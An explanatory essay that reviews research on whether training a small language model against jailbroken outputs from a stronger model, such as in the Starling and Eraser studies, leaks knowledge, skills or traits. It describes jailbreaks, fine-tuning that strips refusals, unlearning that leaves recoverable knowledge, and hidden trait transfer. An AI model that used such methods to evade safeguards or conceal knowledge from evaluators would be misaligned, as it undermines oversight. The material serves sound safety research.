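# Training on jailbroken outputs as negative examples: what knowledge leaks to the trained model

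## Harmful completions as negative examples: the practice and the question

A negative example is a text that developers use to train a language model to be less likely to produce that text or similar ones. In safety training, negative examples are often harmful completions, which are answers that help with a harmful request, written by a model that was meant to refuse. The developer of a small model may take these answers from a larger, more capable model. Starling, for example, is a small model trained against answers from a jailbroken ChatGPT. The larger model's answers can contain knowledge that the smaller model lacks, so training against them might pass on knowledge that the smaller model should withhold.

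No published experiment seems to have directly measured what knowledge leaks to a model trained on jailbroken outputs as negative examples. There are scattered related results on penalised passwords, code with warning labels, and attempts to make models forget. Understanding them requires a few basic ideas about what training does to a model.

### Probability, loss and fine-tuning

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In an illustration from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

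The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the tokens before it. For almost any long answer that product is minute: a hundred tokens at one half each come to about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Researchers therefore work with the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability, and usually average it over the tokens, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, do when they write out the loss for fine-tuning:

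loss = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. A token with probability 0.44 adds 0.82 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. A high loss means the model assigns the text a low probability.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Pretraining adjusts them to lower the loss on an enormous body of text. The model gains a good deal of knowledge in the process, because it cannot reliably continue "The square root of 4 is" without something that works like arithmetic. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way, but on a much smaller and more deliberately chosen set of texts. Prompting doesn't change the weights, and as Jurafsky and Martin note, whatever a model picks up from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends. So a training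 step on a harmful recipe changes the model, whether the step makes the recipe more or less likely, but pasting the recipe into a chat window does not.

Models learn to refuse harmful requests largely through fine-tuning, but they don't refuse all of them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), jailbreaking has become harder, but users still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The resulting answer may be vague or wrong if the model is weak, or a competent set of instructions if it is strong.

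### Why train against harmful answers

Training a model only on good refusals can leave rare failures in place. Zhao et al. (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that standard reinforcement learning optimises average reward, and a very bad answer that appears once in ten thousand attempts barely changes that average. Their method is designed to find low-reward outputs and lower their probability. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, describes training against a model's most egregious failures as common practice.

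A developer training a small model might take harmful examples from a stronger one because the small model's own harmful answers may be too poor to represent the outputs the developer is worried about. Small developers also often have a strong model's text already, since training on such text (distillation) is a cheap way to improve a small model. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. If a model can gain ability by imitating a thousand good answers, developers have reason to worry about what it might learn from a thousand harmful ones, even when it is trained not to produce them.

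### Four ways in

Developers can use a harmful completion as a negative example by labeling it with a warning, penalizing its tokens, ranking it below another completion in a preference pair, or giving it a low reward. These methods have very different effects on how likely the model is to produce that completion.

With a warning label, the developer wraps the text in words such as "DO NOT USE" and trains on all of it as on any other document. Nothing in the loss marks the text as bad, so training makes it *more* probable after the warning. The developer relies on the trained model to treat the label as a reason to avoid what follows. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) calls this a natural assumption and reports that it failed for insecure code.

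Penalizing tokens reverses the usual aim of training, which is to make the training text more probable. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes gradient ascent as negating the loss, so that each step makes the text less probable. Unlikelihood training uses a separate penalty that grows with the probability of an unwanted token. Neither method needs a better answer to replace the bad one.

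A preference pair supplies that better answer by pairing a chosen response with a rejected one to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, measured against a starting model. For safety training, *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes the natural arrangement, with a refusal as the chosen response and harmful content as the rejected one. The DPO baseline in *QA-LIGN* (2025), for example, draws on 1,600 harmful prompts, with answers from Meta's safety-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as chosen and answers from an uncensored variant of the same model as rejected. Both models come from the same base model, so this set-up had no knowledge from a stronger model to pass on.

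The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes safety pairs in which the rejected half is the model's own earlier answer. For the chosen half, the report compares refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote when given a system prompt. The human refusals, to which the model assigned low probability, raised the refusal rate and caused severe forgetting, while the model's own refusals did neither. This result concerns the *chosen* half, but it suggests that a text's source can matter as much as its content.

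In reinforcement learning, the model usually writes an answer, a procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Roger imagines a model that comes across a bug in its developer's code and exploits it. The developer cannot patch the bug, so it trains the model on the episode with the lowest possible reward. Text from a different model fits this method less easily, because the scored answers are normally the trained model's own.

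The same harmful completions can also be used without changing the model's weights. A developer can train a separate classifier on them to block harmful requests or answers. The *International AI Safety Report* lists such filters among the components that developers add around a model. The classifier learns from the harmful text, but it only outputs a judgment of whether something is harmful, so nobody can get instructions from it. Evaluators can also use the jailbreak prompts to test a finished model without changing its weights. The concern about leaks applies when the completions are used to update the model that people will talk to.

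### What might leak

An invented recipe helps distinguish the possibilities. Suppose a developer wants a model never to give out recipes for a fictitious pastry, the ulmet, and trains it with ulmet recipes from a stronger model as negative examples. Each recipe includes 40 grams of chestnut flour, a detail found nowhere else.

If the trained model can afterwards reproduce the 40 grams, that is a *content leak*. If it has become better at pastry in general, with sensible proportions and oven times for cakes that appear in none of the negatives, that is a *skill leak*. In a *behaviour leak*, the model gives ulmet recipes more readily than before training, and those recipes may well be wrong. In a *trait leak*, the model picks up a trait of the stronger model that the negatives don't mention. For example, if the stronger model tended to name rye bread as its favourite food, the trained model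 might start naming it too, even though none of the stronger model's ulmet recipes mentions rye.

Any of these can occur without the others, and some are harder to detect. The usual safety test sends a model harmful requests and counts the harmful answers. This detects a behaviour leak but can miss a content leak, because a model can store knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured that gap in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they took pairs of one right and one wrong answer and counted how often the right one scored higher. They scored the answers first from the model's visible token probabilities, then with a simple classifier trained on its internal activations. Across some 1,700 questions and three open models, the internal scores showed 40% more knowledge on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions,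 the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, yet the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The questions covered ordinary facts about spouses, authors and record labels, which nobody had trained the models to hide.

Training against harmful completions pushes a model to withhold harmful content. A low rate of harmful answers is therefore equally consistent with a model that learned nothing from its negative examples and one that learned the harmful content but also learned not to output it. Larger samples don't resolve this. If a model gives no harmful answers in 1,000 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that bound applies only to the prompts tested. It may not hold under a new jailbreak, which changes the prompts, or after further fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Chen and colleagues note that even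 benign customisation can erode a model's safety behaviour, and anyone with the hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are downloadable.

### The recovery test

The better check comes from research on unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Deeb and Roger start from a strict idea of removal. For example, if a method has removed the knowledge of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, the resulting weights should not be predictably different from those it would have produced had the answer been the other year. By that standard, almost any training step on a text leaves some information behind, so the practical question is whether anyone can recover it.

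They split a set of unrelated facts in two, fine-tune the model on one part, and test it on the other. The main experiments used 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. Since the facts are independent, fine-tuning cannot teach the model the test answers and can only undo whatever was keeping it from giving them. The control is a model that never saw either part. If the same fine-tuning also improves its score, the facts were not independent and the test is invalid. For facts from pretraining, fine-tuning restored at least 88% of the original accuracy after every unlearning method they tried.

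*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares two methods at points where their models score practically the same on the supposedly forgotten questions. After retraining, one consistently regains less than the other, a difference the earlier scores did not show. *SoK* (2026), a review, argues for judging forgetting partly by how easily a model relearns. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that extra emphasis on a prompt's keywords can revive "forgotten" knowledge even without retraining.

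Applying the test to harmful negatives requires a different control. Unlearning starts with knowledge the model already had, but here the penalty itself may have given the model the knowledge. The control should therefore be a model that went through the same training without the negatives. Researchers then fine-tune both models on some of the ulmet facts and test them on the rest. If the model trained against the recipes does better, the negatives leaked knowledge. If it does no better, that is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, since a longer or cleverer attempt might still extract the knowledge.

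### Two opposing expectations

Roger disputes the assumption that a model should never produce a text that only ever appears with the lowest possible reward. A reasonable person might think that penalizing a text cannot teach it, because imitation teaches by making a text more likely and a penalty makes it less likely. On that view, none of this is needed.

An example from Jurafsky and Martin shows why this view is plausible. They illustrate preference training with a question about how to embezzle money, where the chosen answer begins "Embezzling is a felony" and the rejected one "Start by creating fake expense reports". The answers differ from the first word, so a model can satisfy the training by making the refusal's opening likely and "Start" unlikely, without storing any of the advice that follows. The loss also covers the later tokens, so the updates affect them too, but nothing forces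 the weights to keep the details. And a model whose training data never mentioned an ulmet already gives "40 grams of chestnut flour" a low probability, so training can't lower it much further.

The opposing expectation is that a model must represent a text in order to avoid it. In Roger's example, a model that writes normal code but avoids one particular bug needs some way to tell that bug from everything else. Similarly, if a secret character could be any of 26, a model with no information about it gives each a probability of about 3.8%. If training lowers only the correct character's probability to nearly zero, the weights now encode which one it is, and a user who can read the probabilities can identify it by finding the one near zero. A commenter on Roger's forum post, *LLMs sometimes generate purely negatively reinforced text*, wrote that the model learns "these are the things to avoid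 saying", which may make the whole cluster easier to pick out.

Other evidence gives limited support to the same view. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan, up to a quarter of the total. Models trained on more 4chan had a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, and up to a point this made them easier to steer away from toxic output. So representing something bad can help a model avoid it. But these models learned the representation through ordinary imitation of toxic text, and the experiment doesn't show whether penalizing such text would have produced one.

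Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, give a reason to doubt that a model must use an answer in order to avoid it. They asked models questions such as what is *not* the capital of Spain, and in 37–71% of cases the models repeated the answer they had given to the plain question. Where negation worked, the network mostly suppressed the retrieval of "Madrid" and promoted a stock alternative such as "Paris", rather than using "Madrid" to work out what to exclude. Avoidance in a language model can therefore be cruder than the argument supposes. However, the study tested negation in prompts, and the models already knew the answers.

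What the model learns probably depends largely on what the training contrasts with the harmful text. If the alternative is a flat refusal, the model only has to suppress a topic or an opening phrase. If it is a harmless text that differs in a few details, the model can learn only from those details. It also matters whether the harmful text is new to the model. Roger points out that ChatGPT could already produce most of what people extract with jailbreaks before its safety training, so those jailbreaks are poor evidence that penalised text teaches anything. A weak model trained with a strong model's answers as negative examples is a different case, because it may never have been able to write those answers.

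## Starling: a small model trained against ChatGPT's jailbroken answers

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment*, Bhardwaj and Poria (2023) jailbroke ChatGPT and used its harmful answers as negative examples for Vicuna-7B, a much smaller and far weaker open model. Vicuna is a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT, so it already wrote somewhat like ChatGPT.

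ChatGPT also supplied the questions. The researchers had it propose ten topics, ten subtopics for each, and 20 harmful questions per subtopic. Two subtopics, one of them chemistry, didn't yield enough questions, which left 1,960. For each question, ChatGPT wrote up to five conversations in which someone tries to coax harmful information out of an assistant, which stays safe and helpful. This produced 9,536 safe conversations. The researchers then used a jailbreak to make ChatGPT write harmful replies to the same questions, which produced 7,356 harmful conversations.

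The subjects where leaked knowledge would be most worrying have the fewest harmful conversations per question. Science and technology has 2.6 and health and medicine has 2.3, compared with 4.8 for philosophy and ethics and 4.7 for mathematics and logic. Science and health together make up roughly 870 of the 7,356 conversations, or about 12%.

### Two ways to train Vicuna

The first strategy, which produced the safe-only model, used no harmful answers. The researchers fine-tuned Vicuna on 7,356 safe conversations, 13,434 ordinary questions with ChatGPT's answers, and 20,790 ShareGPT conversations, included to stop the model from forgetting what it knew. They computed the loss only on the assistant's replies.

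The second strategy began with an extra stage, in which the researchers trained Vicuna for 200 steps on safe conversations paired with their harmful counterparts. The loss was meant to pull the model toward the safe conversations and away from the harmful ones. The researchers then dropped the harmful data and continued as in the first strategy, which produced the mixed model. They expected the early stage to make the model more cautious, so that the later training would start further from harmful behaviour.

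The loss for the first 200 steps was:

loss = (S + 1 × U − 0.1 × F) / N

S is the total negative log-likelihood of the safe answers in a batch. F is the same total for harmful answers that are already likely under Vicuna (negative log-likelihood of 1.0 or less), and U is the total for less likely harmful answers (above 1.0). N is the number of answers in the batch. The paper writes the log-likelihood as a sum over tokens, but a threshold of 1.0 makes sense only for an average per token, because the sum would exceed 1.0 for almost every answer longer than a few words. An average of 1.0 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.37.

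Training lowers the loss. Lowering S makes the safe answers more probable, as in ordinary fine-tuning. F has a minus sign, so training raises it, which is gradient ascent at a tenth of the usual strength, and makes the familiar harmful answers less probable. U has a plus sign and a weight of 1, just like S, so training makes the unfamiliar harmful answers *more* probable.

Bhardwaj and Poria deliberately trained the model toward harmful answers whose loss was above the threshold, although they could have ignored those answers instead. When they kept raising the loss on harmful answers, the model eventually stopped generating text, and a larger weight on the penalty had the same effect. Gradient ascent doesn't weaken as an answer becomes improbable, so something has to stop it.

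### What the reversal does to unfamiliar answers

A batch might contain two harmful answers, with negative log-likelihoods of 0.8 and 2.3. A typical token has a probability of about 0.45 in the first and 0.10 in the second. Ignoring the division by N, the first contributes −0.1 × 0.8 = −0.08 and the second contributes 2.3.

Training can reduce the total by raising the first number or lowering the second. Raising the first from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces the total by 0.01, while lowering the second from 2.3 to 2.2 reduces it by 0.1. Per unit of change, training therefore pulls the model toward the unfamiliar answer ten times as strongly as it pushes the model away from the familiar one.

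Training moves a harmful answer's average loss per token toward the threshold of 1.0, raising it if it starts at 0.8 and lowering it if it starts at 2.3. The formula doesn't reward making a harmful answer very improbable. For a 100-token answer, lowering the loss from 2.3 to 1.0 would raise the answer's probability by a factor of about 10⁵⁶, though 200 training steps may not have taken many answers that far.

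An answer that contains something the weak model doesn't know is often unfamiliar to it. A model that was never trained on text about ulmets, the invented pastry, would probably give an ulmet recipe a high loss. Under this formula, the first 200 steps would then train it to write ulmet recipes, so these supposed negative examples would act as distillation.

However, the threshold doesn't cleanly separate new facts from old ones, because it applies to the average over an answer, which also depends on tone and formatting. A fluent answer with one unfamiliar quantity could easily average less than 1.0, and training would then make that quantity less likely along with the rest of the answer. Vicuna's earlier training on ChatGPT conversations would have made ChatGPT's phrasing familiar, which probably kept some answers below the threshold. The paper doesn't report how many harmful answers were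 above or below it.

Vicuna's exposure to the harmful conversations was also brief. On a single processor, the stated settings amount to 32 conversations per step, so 200 steps would cover 6,400 conversations, about half of them harmful. Vicuna would then have seen fewer than half of all the harmful conversations, once each, though more processors would raise that number. It was then trained on three passes through more than 40,000 harmless conversations, which may have erased some of what it had learned or only made it less likely to appear in its answers.

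### Better at judging, easier to jailbreak

For the main safety test, the researchers took 200 harmful questions from an earlier study and asked each model every question in three ways: plainly, with a request to reason step by step, and inside their own jailbreak. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful. On a sample of 400 answers, its verdicts matched those of three human experts more than 98% of the time.

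A separate benchmark measured helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness by checking which of two ready-made answers the model assigned a higher probability. The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| | Vicuna-7B | Safe-only model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, plain question | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
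| Harmful answers, step-by-step prompt | 53.2% | 48.5% | 57.0% |
| Harmful answers, jailbreak | 87.5% | 76.5% | 85.5% |
| Harmlessness score | 68.9 | 70.7 | 81.0 |
| Helpfulness score | 55.9 | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| Honesty score | 59.0 | 59.0 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 47.18 | 46.69 | 46.49 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.99 | 48.90 | 49.60 |

The mixed model gave more harmful answers than the safe-only model under all three kinds of prompting, and slightly more than the original Vicuna under two of them. The jailbreak result is especially bad for the training method, because the same jailbreak had produced the harmful training data. Yet the mixed model's harmlessness score was ten points above the safe-only model's and twelve above Vicuna's.

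These differences amount to few questions. The gaps between the safe-only and mixed models under the three prompts are 7, 17 and 18 questions out of 200. The ten-point gap in harmlessness is only five or six questions, since that part of the benchmark has about 50. The paper reports one model for each strategy, so another training run might have come out differently. But with a second version of the jailbreak, the mixed model again gave more harmful answers than the safe-only model (86.5% against 82.5%).

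A model can improve on one test and get worse on the other because the tasks differ. The benchmark requires a model to recognise the better of two finished answers, while the jailbreak test requires it to write its own answer to a prompt designed to make it comply. A model that has seen thousands of safe and harmful replies to the same questions could learn to tell them apart without becoming less likely to write the harmful ones.

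### Instability or a behaviour leak

Bhardwaj and Poria suggest that the harmful data made training unstable and that this left noise in the model. Within the first 200 steps, the model's MMLU score fell by more than 1.5 points and its TruthfulQA score by 0.5. With more steps on harmful data, the model became less likely to produce text and its MMLU score dropped sharply, so the researchers stopped at 200. Training on safe data alone did not cause these problems.

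Fine-tuning can also easily weaken a model's refusals by accident. The researchers trained another copy of Vicuna only on ShareGPT conversations, without the jailbroken answers, and it gave harmful answers to 9.5% of the plain questions, compared with 2.5% for the original. So the mixed model's 5.0% on plain questions doesn't by itself show that the harmful data weakened its refusals.

But the finished mixed model shows little other sign of noise. Its MMLU score is 0.2 points below the safe-only model's, and its TruthfulQA score is higher. General damage can also make a model *harder* to jailbreak, because a model that gets worse at following instructions also gets worse at following harmful ones. In *Eraser*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) penalised sequences of random tokens in a small Llama 2 chat model. The model's average score on seven general benchmarks fell by about two points, and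 the success rate of one jailbreak fell from 19.6% to 5.4%.

The rival explanation is a behaviour leak. For 200 steps, the loss trained Vicuna at full strength to answer some harmful questions with harmful answers. Researchers do this on purpose to remove a model's refusals. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, for example, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) jailbreak a copy of a model by fine-tuning it on a small set of harmful answers. If enough of ChatGPT's answers were above the threshold, Starling's recipe included some of the same training.

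The behaviour leak seems at least as plausible as instability, but the experiment can't separate them. Unlike the safe-only model, the mixed model was trained on harmful data and for 200 extra steps at twice the learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, and the researchers found training very sensitive to it. Training a third model for the same 200 steps, but ignoring harmful answers above the threshold, could help separate the two explanations. If that model were as easy to jailbreak as the mixed model, imitation of the unfamiliar answers could not be the main cause.

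### Nobody tested for harmful knowledge

None of these results shows whether Vicuna learned anything harmful from ChatGPT. An answer doesn't have to be correct to be judged harmful, so a model that confidently invents a useless procedure scores the same as one that gives a working procedure. Many of the 200 questions also need no specialist knowledge, since their categories are racist, stereotypical, sexist, illegal, toxic and harmful. MMLU might reveal a broad gain in ability, but it could easily miss a few hundred new facts about dangerous subjects.

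The two Starling models are still close to suitable for the recovery test. The safe-only model could serve as the control, and the test could use facts that appear only in the harmful conversations. An ideal control would also go through the first 200 steps, with only the safe conversations.

The conversations are public, but the mixed model apparently isn't. According to the model card from DeCLaRe Lab, the researchers' group, the downloadable Starling is the safe-only model. In the card, which includes an update from February 2024, the lab promises to release the mixed model "soon". Anyone who wants to run the test will probably have to repeat the training, which is cheap by current standards.

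### Later recipes

Bhardwaj and Poria mention that one could instead jailbreak the model being trained and use its own answers. They thought this might suit large models and left it to future work. It would also have been possible with Vicuna, since their jailbreak got harmful answers from it on 87.5% of the test questions. They said they relied on ChatGPT because it is good at spotting harmful questions and answering them safely, which is a reason to use its safe answers but not its harmful ones.

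In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) ran jailbreaks on four Llama and Qwen models and collected between 2,153 and 6,410 harmful answers from each. They then trained each model with DPO, using its own harmful answers as the rejected responses and safe answers from two unrelated models as the chosen ones. Successful attacks fell by 10–30%, including on topics and jailbreak styles that were not in the training data. The training also made the largest Llama model refuse many harmless requests. Since each model had generated the harmful text itself, training on it probably taught the model few, if any, new harmful facts.

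Zhao and colleagues use a jailbroken copy of the original model to write its negative examples, so most of the content should be things the original already knew. But someone else wrote the small set of answers used to jailbreak the copy, and some material from those answers could reappear in the negative examples.

Other developers avoid training the model they release on other models' harmful answers. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a reward model on rejected answers from five open models, some of them obtained with jailbreaks. The reward model then scores the released model's own answers during reinforcement learning. The released model receives these scores but never trains on the harmful text, so much less of the knowledge in that text can reach it. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the safety data from that work. *Towards Identification and Intervention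 of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by removing the harmful answers from a well-known dataset of about 5,000 harmful requests and training only on the refusals.

Researchers have continued to penalise harmful answers from other models directly, mostly calling it unlearning. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) state in *Large Language Model Unlearning* that the harmful answers need not come from the model being trained. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) still use gradient ascent on harmful responses in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, but restrict which weights it can change.

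Eraser is the closest successor to Starling. Lu and colleagues had an uncensored model with 30 billion weights answer 520 harmful questions, then penalised those answers in a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights. Like Starling's, their penalty has a threshold, set at an average loss of 2, but above it the penalty switches off instead of changing sign. The penalty would therefore not push the loss of the harmful answer at 2.3 in the earlier example up or down if that answer were alone in its batch. Two other terms in the loss preserve the model's original refusals and its answers to ordinary questions about things mentioned in the harmful text.

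The results were much better than Starling's. Success rates for four kinds of attack fell from between 20% and 67% to between 1% and 9%, and the MMLU score barely changed, from 47.03 to 47.02. When the researchers replaced the harmful answers in the full recipe with random tokens, one jailbreak's success rate fell only from 19.6% to 19.0%. With the real harmful answers it fell to 0.6%, so their content clearly mattered.

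Lu and colleagues argue that the harmful answers can come from another model because different answers to a question resemble one another, so training a model to forget one should help it forget the others. This makes sense if the small model could already roughly answer the question. But if an answer contained a fact that only the larger model had learned, the small model had nothing to forget, and penalizing that answer may have exposed it to the fact for the first time. The tests counted harmful answers and measured general ability, so they wouldn't have detected whether the small model learned new facts this way.

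## Distillation: what a weaker model takes from a stronger model's text

Developers usually train on a stronger model's text so that their own model will imitate it, whereas Starling and Eraser trained models to avoid such text. Imitation is still the natural comparison, because penalizing harmful answers would hardly teach a weak model anything if copying them taught it nothing. Weak models do learn from copying. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmless chemistry answers closed about 39% of the gap between the two models on harmful chemistry tasks, and that training on harmful answers closed more.

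### Jailbroken answers are sometimes much worse

How much a model can learn from a harmful answer depends on whether the answer is correct, which is hard to check. Grading dangerous instructions takes an expert, and there is usually no unrestricted version of the same model to compare with. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by using questions with known answers and making models treat those questions as forbidden.

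They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, 1,000 school mathematics problems and a set of harder competition problems. They made Llama models refuse to answer such questions, either through a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) or by fine-tuning on refusals. With the right system prompt, Llama 3.1 70B refused more than 99% of the school problems.

A third version relied on a model's existing safety training. The researchers had GPT-4o reword the school problems to be about bombs, for example, without changing the arithmetic. Rewording could accidentally make a problem harder, so they also made a version about unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects. They kept a problem only if the model could solve the unicorn version.

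Finally, they jailbroke the models in eight ways and checked the answers. Refusals didn't count as wrong answers, so the measure separates how often a jailbreak works from how good the resulting answers are:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The original accuracy is the model's accuracy before it was taught to refuse. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%.

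The loss of accuracy from jailbreaking (the "jailbreak tax") ranged from almost nothing to 92%, with the largest loss in mathematics. Jailbreaks with similar success rates reduced accuracy by very different amounts. The best ones barely reduced it, so the refusal training had left the models' abilities mostly intact, and the jailbreaks themselves caused the losses.

A strong model's jailbroken answers can therefore be worse than a weak model's ordinary ones. A jailbreak tax of 92% would take a model from 90% accuracy to about 7%, leaving little correct knowledge in its answers to leak. When the tax is low, the answers are nearly as good as the strong model's usual ones. Bhardwaj and Poria didn't measure how accurate ChatGPT's harmful answers were, so it's hard to know how much Vicuna could have learned from them, even by copying.

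### Skills that stay in the teacher's weights

A model can also have a skill that its outputs don't show. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a student picks up such a skill from its teacher.

They began by training a small language model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean text, aiming to then remove its Korean and keep its English. They also trained a control model of the same design on only the English half. In a parallel experiment with arithmetic, they aimed to remove multiplication and division and keep addition and subtraction.

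Next, they trained the bilingual model to copy the control's token probabilities on both languages, until the two models gave nearly identical outputs. They did the same with a model that started from random weights. Both students' outputs now looked like those of a model that had never learned Korean.

Then they fine-tuned all three models on Korean text for 500 steps, trying several learning rates and recording the fastest progress. The formerly bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the control learned it. The student that started from random weights learned it at about the control's speed. So two models can behave almost identically while one still has most of a skill in its weights.

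In practice, a developer has no perfect control to copy. The researchers therefore suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with three existing unlearning methods, one of which combines gradient ascent on Korean with ordinary training on English. They then distilled each suppressed model into a student with random starting weights. The suppressed models relearned Korean quickly, while their students learned it much more slowly, some at close to the control's speed.

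Students relearned the removed skills more easily when those skills were poorly suppressed in their teacher. In arithmetic, one method left its teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on the skills to remove, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method. The first teacher's student regained multiplication and division more easily than the other teacher's student, but less easily than its own teacher did.

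Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried a method that needs less. They damaged the suppressed model by shrinking its weights and mixing in noise, then repaired it by distillation from the undamaged copy. More damage removed more of the hidden skill but took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as resistant to relearning as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and it took 60–80% of the computation.

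These were small models, and Korean is a much broader skill than knowing how to make one dangerous substance. Still, the result is fairly strong, because the students copied the teacher's full probabilities for every token, which contain far more information than the text alone, and mostly didn't learn the suppressed skill.

Refusals hide knowledge in a similar way. A strong model's refusal to give an ulmet recipe doesn't mention the 40 grams of chestnut flour, so a weak model that copies the refusal has no obvious way to learn the quantity. A jailbreak gets the strong model to write the quantity down. A developer who collects these harmful completions copies knowledge from the strong model's weights into the weak model's training data.

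### Traits that no reader would find in the text

The student models in Lee and colleagues' work started from random weights. A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher can learn things from the teacher's text that no reader would notice there. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and named it in *Subliminal Learning*.

In the standard experiment, researchers give a model a system prompt telling it that it loves owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They keep only the properly formatted lists. They then fine-tune another copy of the original model on about 10,000 of these lists, without the system prompt. When they ask this copy for its favourite animal, it often answers "owl".

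Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to actors and politicians. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on lists from a teacher prompted to favour him, compared with 0.06% for a control trained on ordinary lists. For a teacher that favoured pandas, a simple classifier could barely tell the teacher's lists from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is guessing.

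The effect varied a lot, though. It was weaker in Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral. Qwen became *less* likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on number lists from teachers that favoured those animals. The effect also appeared when the teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers, but was generally weaker.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs then moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher, according to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026).

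A toy model with two weights shows why. Each input has two numbers. The model multiplies each number by the matching weight and adds the results to get its output. Suppose the numbers are (1, 2) for a question about owls and (2, −3) for a request to continue a list.

1. Training the teacher to favour owls raises its output on the owl question. With a step size of 0.1, its weights change by (0.1, 0.2).
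2. This also changes its output on the list request, by 2 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.2 = −0.4.
3. The student trains to match that change of −0.4 on the list request. Its weights change by 0.1 × (−0.4) × (2, −3) = (−0.08, 0.12).
4. The student's output on the owl question therefore changes by −0.08 + 2 × 0.12 = +0.16.

The student now favours owls slightly more, although it trained only on the list. The overlap between the two inputs is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−3) = −4. This overlap affects the result twice, when the teacher changes and when the student copies the teacher, so the student's shift is proportional to the overlap squared and can't be negative.

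In a real network, the numbers attached to an input depend on the weights. A student that starts from different weights may have an overlap of +3 where the teacher has −4. The product is then negative, so copying the teacher on that input would push the student away from owls. Over many inputs, the pushes toward and away from owls could largely cancel out.

If a penalty pushes the student away from the teacher's output on the list, every sign in the third and fourth steps of the toy model flips, and the student favours owls *less*. This suggests that a penalized text could still pass on information about the model that wrote it, but as an aversion instead of a preference.

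This explanation doesn't quite fit the standard experiment, which changes only the teacher's prompt, not its weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed addition to a model's internal activations, that has much the same effect as the teacher's prompt.

### Does the effect need a shared starting point?

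The first experiments suggested that a model's preferences pass to another model through number lists more reliably when the two share a base. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the lists didn't reliably pass on animal preferences between models with different bases. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

Tang and colleagues tested this more systematically with Pythia, a set of small open models whose starting weights and order of training data are known. They trained many students on lists from biased teachers and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. This happened to 97% of students when teacher and student came from the same model. The share fell to 19% when both the starting weights and the data order differed, still far more than chance would produce.

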